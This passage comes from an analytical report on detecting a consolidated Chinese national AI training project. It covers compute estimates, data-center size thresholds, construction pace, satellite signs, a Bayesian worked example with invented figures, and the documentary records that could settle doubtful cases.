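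American export licences could change this quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that China could build some of the world's largest AI data centers if the United States exported three million H200s to it in 2026. That is about three million H100 equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total AI capacity. A site full of H200s could match Colossus 2 using 1.6 GW, so an analyst looking only for sites of at least 2 GW would miss it.

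Crossing the 2 GW threshold would not by itself suggest that the state is behind a campus. Epoch AI projects that a campus Microsoft is building in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, and Envision says its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab will exceed 2 GW. Analysts can also mistake a smaller campus for one of 2 GW. An early Epoch AI estimate for a building on the Wisconsin campus was nearly four times too high, and the same error would make a 550 MW campus appear to be 2 GW.

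### A threshold that moves

Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, fitted a trend to ten successive records since August 2024. One site set several of them as it expanded. The record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. When he varied the underlying estimates within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

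The record for computing capacity at a single site doesn't rise smoothly, so a dated list of the largest sites is a better guide than the trend line. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projected a record of 2 million H100e in October 2027, 3.5 million in November and 3.7 million in January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is due. The trend line would put the record at about 5 million by then.

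The 2 GW threshold should therefore hold until about the autumn of 2027. Matching Hyperion on Ascend 910Cs would then take 6.7 to 7.8 GW and more chips than China has today, even counting those that Chinese companies rent abroad. By 2028, an analyst looking only for a Chinese site that matched the world record would probably find nothing, even if the state had put half the country's chips in one place. The share of China's own chips at a single site would be a better test by then.

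### A quarter of the country's chips

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that China has about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate comes from counting chips by source:

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 |

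Rented chips can't be used in a Gansu campus, so the share test should use only the other three rows, which total about 1.8 million H100e. Adding their low and high ends gives a range of about 1.1 to 3.0 million. Epoch AI's 15 percent share for China implies a much higher total of 4.7 million, but that may include chips that Chinese companies control abroad.

A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, starting from demand. In it, Nick Corvino estimated that serving users requires at least 431,000 H100e and training another 128,000. He multiplied the sum by five because he assumed that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. He considered anything from 10 to 30 percent possible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weaker support for the figure than it looks, and ChinaTalk acknowledges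 that both could be wrong by a similar amount.

The official total is somewhat higher. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity in June 2026, up 177 percent from a year earlier. That equals about 2.2 million H100s if officials counted in 16-bit arithmetic.

If ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million is right, Horinger has about 4.5 percent of the AI chips in China and the Bayin campus has about 7 percent. In the United States, Colossus 2 has about 5 percent of the national total, if Americans have 70 percent of the world's roughly 32 million H100e. It is therefore normal for the largest sites to have about 5 percent each. A site with a quarter of a country's chips would have five times that share, and no American company has come near that concentration at one site.

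A quarter of 1.8 million is 450,000 H100e, which would need 0.8 to 0.95 GW on Ascend 910Cs. DeepSeek and Z.ai each have plans for 1 GW, so either company could set off this alarm alone. They couldn't both fill their sites with 910Cs soon, because together they would need more than half of the country's chips. Z.ai has finished its data center but switched on only part of it, according to a Bloomberg source cited by Tom's Hardware, which is consistent with a chip shortage. The source says Z.ai will use the site to train its own GLM models.

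A site's share of the national total has to be calculated with both figures from the same date. Bayin's projected 388,000 H100e would be 21 percent of the 1.8 million total, close to the threshold. But Bayin won't reach that size until late 2027, and Huawei's 2026 output alone could raise the total to about 2.7 million, which would make Bayin's share 14 percent.

Estimates for single sites can also change a lot. The June 2026 data behind Epoch AI's chart of record sites put Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at 130,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the chips in China. Epoch AI's directory now lists it at 32,000, or less than 2 percent, probably because the analysts revised their assumptions about the chips inside. An analyst should treat any share below about 15 percent as within the range of such revisions.

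A national effort may also differ from commercial building in the size of its training runs. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, equivalent to about 38,000 H100e if they were 910Cs. Tech Buzz China questions whether this is technically plausible, but the claim still suggests what a commercial developer considers a large run. Epoch AI wrote in late 2025 that the largest run in two years' time could use about 2.5 million H100e if past growth continued. To match such a run in 2027, the Chinese state would need more than all the chips in the country, so a national project with that aim would almost certainly have to take chips from other users.

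### What would count as too fast

Halls at Horinger and Ulanqab took one to two years, or a little more, to go from cleared land to operation. One hall built in four months would be weak evidence of a national effort, because xAI opened Colossus 1 in 122 days and Alibaba says its modular halls take 100 days. A better measure is how much power a builder adds each month at one site, starting from bare ground.

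Colossus 2 is the best example of a private company building quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that xAI projected 12 months to reach 1 GW of facility power, or about 64 MW of IT power a month. Actual construction was slower. In April 2026, 13 months after xAI bought the warehouse, the site had about half the computing capacity it later reached. By November it had 946 MW of IT power, an average of 47 MW a month over the 20 months since the purchase. Envision added about 9 MW a month in its first phase at Galaxy and would need to add about 40 MW a month to meet its deadline.

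A rate of 100 MW a month would be about twice xAI's. Sustaining it for six months from bare ground would mean starting about eleven halls the size of those at Bayin at once and finishing them all within that time. This would be very unusual for a company, since customers usually order in phases and lenders like to see one phase rented before they fund the next. The state could ignore both constraints, but so could a rich private developer, so the most likely innocent explanation is a company with a large order and ready-made parts.

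Chip supply would limit the pace before construction did. Filling 100 MW a month at 1.5 kW per chip would take about 67,000 Ascend chips, more than half of Huawei's average monthly output in 2026. If eleven halls appeared in six months and their fans then stood still for a year, that would suggest the builder had rushed construction without having chips to install.

Fast work is also less surprising in China than elsewhere. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend". The halls in Inner Mongolia with known construction dates don't support that claim for data centers, but emergency hospitals show how fast the state can build when it chooses. It might not rush a project planned for 2030, because it has no need to.

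### Signs on the ground

Huawei repeats its designs, and landlords with a single tenant often do too, so twenty identical halls would be strong evidence of one customer. A national project must have one customer, but a commercial site built for ByteDance or Alibaba would look the same in satellite images.

Cooling equipment going in at one site while other sites stall is probably the most informative sign that images can provide, because China is short of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) describes a system Huawei announced for late 2026, with 524 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 265,000 H100e. It would need about 524,000 of the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make only about 320,000 of those in 2026. If anyone builds a full SuperCluster soon, other customers for the same chip will have to wait, and the delay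 may show at their campuses.

Delays are common, though, as VNET's western halls and Huawei's unbuilt Building 3 show. An operator can also install its chillers on time and then wait for chips, which would be visible only as idle fans. To detect a diversion, an analyst would need images of perhaps a dozen campuses every month or two. Epoch AI's images of Horinger and Bayin are far sparser than that.

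Dense fibre trenching between campuses might reveal a plan to combine them, because chips at separate sites can train one model only over very fast links. But China has built more than 70 high-capacity data links between its computing hubs and other regions, according to Xinhua, and carriers dig trenches all over the clusters. A new trench between two campuses with different owners would be more suggestive. However, it would be visible only for the few weeks before the crew filled it in, and a satellite image can't show whether it holds fibre or water pipes.

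Unusual security could point to a national effort. Strict access control, such as the face scans in Ulanqab, is normal at commercial sites, but a double fence with patrol roads, air defences or a closed public highway would not be. No commercial landlord needs these measures, and they are visible from above. However, they could instead protect a military data center unrelated to training a large model.

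### A worked example

An analyst who sees several of these signs at once will be tempted to treat each as separate evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much that can mislead. It says that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

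Suppose that one in every hundred very large new campuses belongs to a national project and the rest are commercial. One in ten of the commercial campuses has a single large customer, and the others have many owners. The table gives the chance of seeing each sign at each kind of campus. All of these numbers are invented to show the method.

| Sign | National project | Commercial, one large customer | Commercial, many owners |
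|---|---|---|---|
| Identical halls | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| One operator | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Halls started together | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Work stalls at other sites | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The analyst finds a campus with all four signs. The simple approach is to work out how common each sign is among commercial campuses in general. Identical halls appear at 27 percent of them, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 27, or about 3.3. The ratio is also about 3.3 for a single operator, 4.7 for halls started together, and 4.2 for stalled work elsewhere. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 218, which raises the odds of a national project from 1:99 to about 2.2:1. The analyst therefore concludes that there is a 69 percent chance of a national project.

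That answer is wrong because the signs aren't independent. A single large customer would order identical halls from one operator and start them together, so a commercial campus with one of these signs is likely to have the others. The correct method is to count the campuses that show all four signs. A single national project would show all four about 32 percent of the time. About two of the 99 commercial campuses would also show all four, nearly always because they had one large customer. The chance that the analyst's campus is the national project is 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 1.96), or about 14 percent.

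More signs of the same kind would hardly help, because one commercial campus in ten has a single large customer and is just as likely to show them as a consolidated national effort is. Together, the first three signs can therefore raise the odds of a national effort at most tenfold, although the simple approach multiplies the odds by 52.

The starting odds matter as much as the images. A campus showing the same four signs would have about a 65 percent chance of belonging to a national project if one in ten new campuses did, but less than a 2 percent chance if only one in a thousand did.

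A different kind of evidence, such as a tender naming a national body as the only user of the campus, can raise the probability much more. If 30 percent of national projects leaked such a document and 0.3 percent of commercial campuses produced one by error or exaggeration, the likelihood ratio would be 100, and finding one would raise the probability from 14 to 94 percent. The evidence has to be new information, so a newspaper article by someone who had studied the same satellite images would add almost nothing.

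### What would look like a national project and not be one

Fifteen companies have built data centers at a "mega-cluster" in Wuhu, in eastern China, though its state planning, size and nickname borrowed from OpenAI's project suggest a single national effort. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* summarises a Financial Times report on the site, which is part of Beijing's effort to improve oversight of the country's scattered data centers. The companies' combined investment is 37 billion dollars, which at Epoch AI's typical cost would pay for about 1 GW, or an average of 65 MW per company. Huawei and the other companies may share a district and a power supply without sharing any computing.

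Satellite images of Wuhu would show a very large group of data center halls, but Epoch AI would not count them as one data center because they have different owners. Even buildings that count as one site "may or may not be networked together", so a large total capacity for one campus doesn't prove that its chips can train one model together.

The largest source of future false alarms is probably the government's spending plan. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* says the money would come mainly from state investment funds and sovereign debt, including special government bonds that usually run for more than ten years. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $295 billion would pay for 7.8 GW, and more at China's lower building costs. If Beijing approves the plan, state-owned gigawatt campuses run by China Mobile or China Telecom and paid for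 by national bonds could become common. Analysts who treated state ownership as a strong sign of a consolidated national effort in 2026 could then no longer do so.

Official descriptions of China's national computing platform can make commercial building look like a consolidated effort. Xinhua says the platform will "centrally pool" the country's computing resources, but more than 10,000 companies buy computing on it from over 200 providers. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes officials presenting the same network as a public utility. A grid shared by many customers is nearly the opposite of a single training project. The arrangement would matter more if the government could order the providers to stop serving those customers, but no published rule gives it that power.

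Attention from senior officials is also weak evidence of a consolidated national effort. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May 2026 and called for self-reliance in software and hardware. Trivium China describes the tour as part of the push for the national network, and notes that Beijing has also repeatedly told local officials not to build wasteful data centers.

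Opening-day claims can set off the share alarm by themselves. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says that the Galaxy campus is designed for a million accelerators and a million petaflops, or one petaflop per chip, which is the 8-bit performance of an Ascend 950. A million of those would equal about 505,000 H100e, or 28 percent of the chips in China, and would take two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. But the campus opened with about 120 MW. If it needs as much power per H100e as Horinger and Bayin do, that is enough for 57,000 to 67,000 H100e, or a little over 3 percent of the chips in China.

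### What the tests would miss

Training spread over several sites is the most serious gap. Five campuses of 400 MW would together reach the 2 GW threshold, though each would be much smaller than Bayin is projected to be. Training across sites is difficult, but it already happens. Ontiveros and colleagues ranked xAI's Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster in operation in 2025, but they left Google out of the comparison because it is so good at training across several data centers.

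China's Future Network Test Facility, which opened in December 2025, links computing centers up to 2,000 kilometres apart. Introl, a company that sells data center services, repeats a claim that the linked centers achieve 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, but its article doesn't say which kind of computing produced the figure. That efficiency would be a major achievement for training one large model but unremarkable for running many separate jobs. Until someone publishes a test with a named model and number of chips, the claim is weak evidence that China could train a model across provinces.

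Adding up each operator's chips across the country can help an analyst detect a consolidated effort spread over several sites. China Mobile's halls in Horinger, Guiyang and elsewhere would then count together. But the total would also include every chip the carrier rents to customers, so a high share for one carrier would be much weaker evidence of consolidation than a high share at one site.

The state could also take over existing halls. If Corvino is right that only about a fifth of China's AI chips are working at any moment, the idle ones would amount to more than 1.4 million H100e. A government that took over Horinger and Bayin alone would have about 204,000 H100e, or 11 percent of the country's chips, without building anything. Chips elsewhere are of many types and spread across many small clusters, so most would be hard to use together. A takeover would be hard to see in satellite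 images, though fans that had been still might start turning. It would be easier to detect in electricity statistics, as a jump in a city's consumption when no new halls had opened.

A search of western China could also miss a national project built elsewhere. Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in the east, is due to reach about 151,000 H100e in December 2027, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, slightly more than Epoch AI projects for Horinger two months later. A government with one very large project might prefer the east because engineers live there and the grid is strong. The east's higher electricity prices would matter less to the government than to a commercial data center landlord.

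By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies also rent about a million H100e abroad, more than they get from any other source. ByteDance's use of an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest uncertainty in that figure. None of this capacity appears in images of western China. A secret state project would be unlikely to use it, because foreign companies own the data centers and Washington could order them to stop serving Chinese customers. But private developers could move their own work abroad, which would free chips in China for the government.

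### What can be hidden

Epoch AI argues that large sites can be found because "it's hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep the chips from overheating. The argument is strong for a site that uses Chinese chips to rival Colossus 2. Such a site would draw 2.0 to 2.4 GW and need 1,200 to 1,400 chillers of the kind xAI uses. At the density VNET plans, it would cover at least 200 hectares, or 20,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. At full power it would use about 21 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than twice the expected 2026 consumption of Ulanqab's data centers.

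A large workforce is also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene took a few thousand construction workers and about two years. A Chinese project twice that size would employ electricians, truck drivers and cooks, some of whom would post videos. Outsiders found the silo field near Hami within five months, even though it had no chillers and far fewer suppliers.

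Cottier thinks few data centers are larger than those already in the database, because Epoch AI's analysts search for the largest first. The list he was writing about had only one Chinese campus, Zhangbei. His reasoning applies to China only for very large sites, and only if someone is looking at images of the right provinces.

Smaller sites are much easier to hide. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 MW are often missed and could add up to significant computing capacity. Twenty 90 MW sites would total 1.8 GW, but connections between chips at different sites would be slow, and a training run across them would probably be much less efficient.

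The best place to hide a national effort would be a well-known campus. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data center could leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". If VNET's unconfirmed tenant at Bayin were a government laboratory instead of ByteDance, Epoch AI's measurements there would be the same. Unlike a missile silo, which is built for one purpose, a data hall can serve a video app one month and a weapons laboratory the next. Only the landlord, the tenant and some engineers would have to keep quiet to hide who is using the chips.

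The state would find it very hard to conceal a consolidated 2 GW site, so analysts can rule one out with satellite monitoring if they keep buying images. It could quite easily conceal a change in who controls an existing campus. Analysts depend on documents and human sources to detect that.

### Records that would decide a doubtful case

A cheap first step is to try to rent the chips. If a campus sells capacity to any customer with a credit line, or offers it on the national platform, its operator isn't reserving it for one project. If the campus has withdrawn its public prices, an analyst should ask its former customers why. Several operators withdrawing their offers in the same month would be a strong sign that capacity was being reassigned to a national effort, and detecting this would cost much less than satellite monitoring.

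Company accounts can show who pays for a campus. VNET and GDS are listed on American exchanges, so they publish annual reports, which usually state how much revenue comes from their largest customers even when they don't name them. A new unnamed customer that accounts for a third of VNET's revenue would be worth investigating. The state-owned carriers also publish accounts, but one campus would be a small item in China Mobile's.

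Energy-saving reviews and server tenders are the best sources for learning what a new site is for. If the finance ministry publishes the state plan's bond records by project, they could show whether the money went to one campus or to dozens. A tender that sends 500,000 chips to one address would be much stronger evidence of a consolidated national effort than one that divides the same number among carriers in eight hubs.

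Local completion filings and rack occupancy figures, which Epoch AI used at Horinger, can also help. If all of a campus's racks were in use a month after it opened, in a district where a quarter of racks are empty, that would suggest a customer with unusual priority for chips.

Chip deliveries might provide the earliest warning. If Huawei's other customers complained of cancelled orders while one campus was filling with chips, that would be evidence of a diversion, whoever had ordered it. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance compete by releasing models every few months, so if the government took a large share of their chips, releases would slow down and their customers would notice shortages. If releases continued at the usual pace while a 2 GW campus opened, the campus would more likely be a business venture, or a project that had obtained its chips from abroad.
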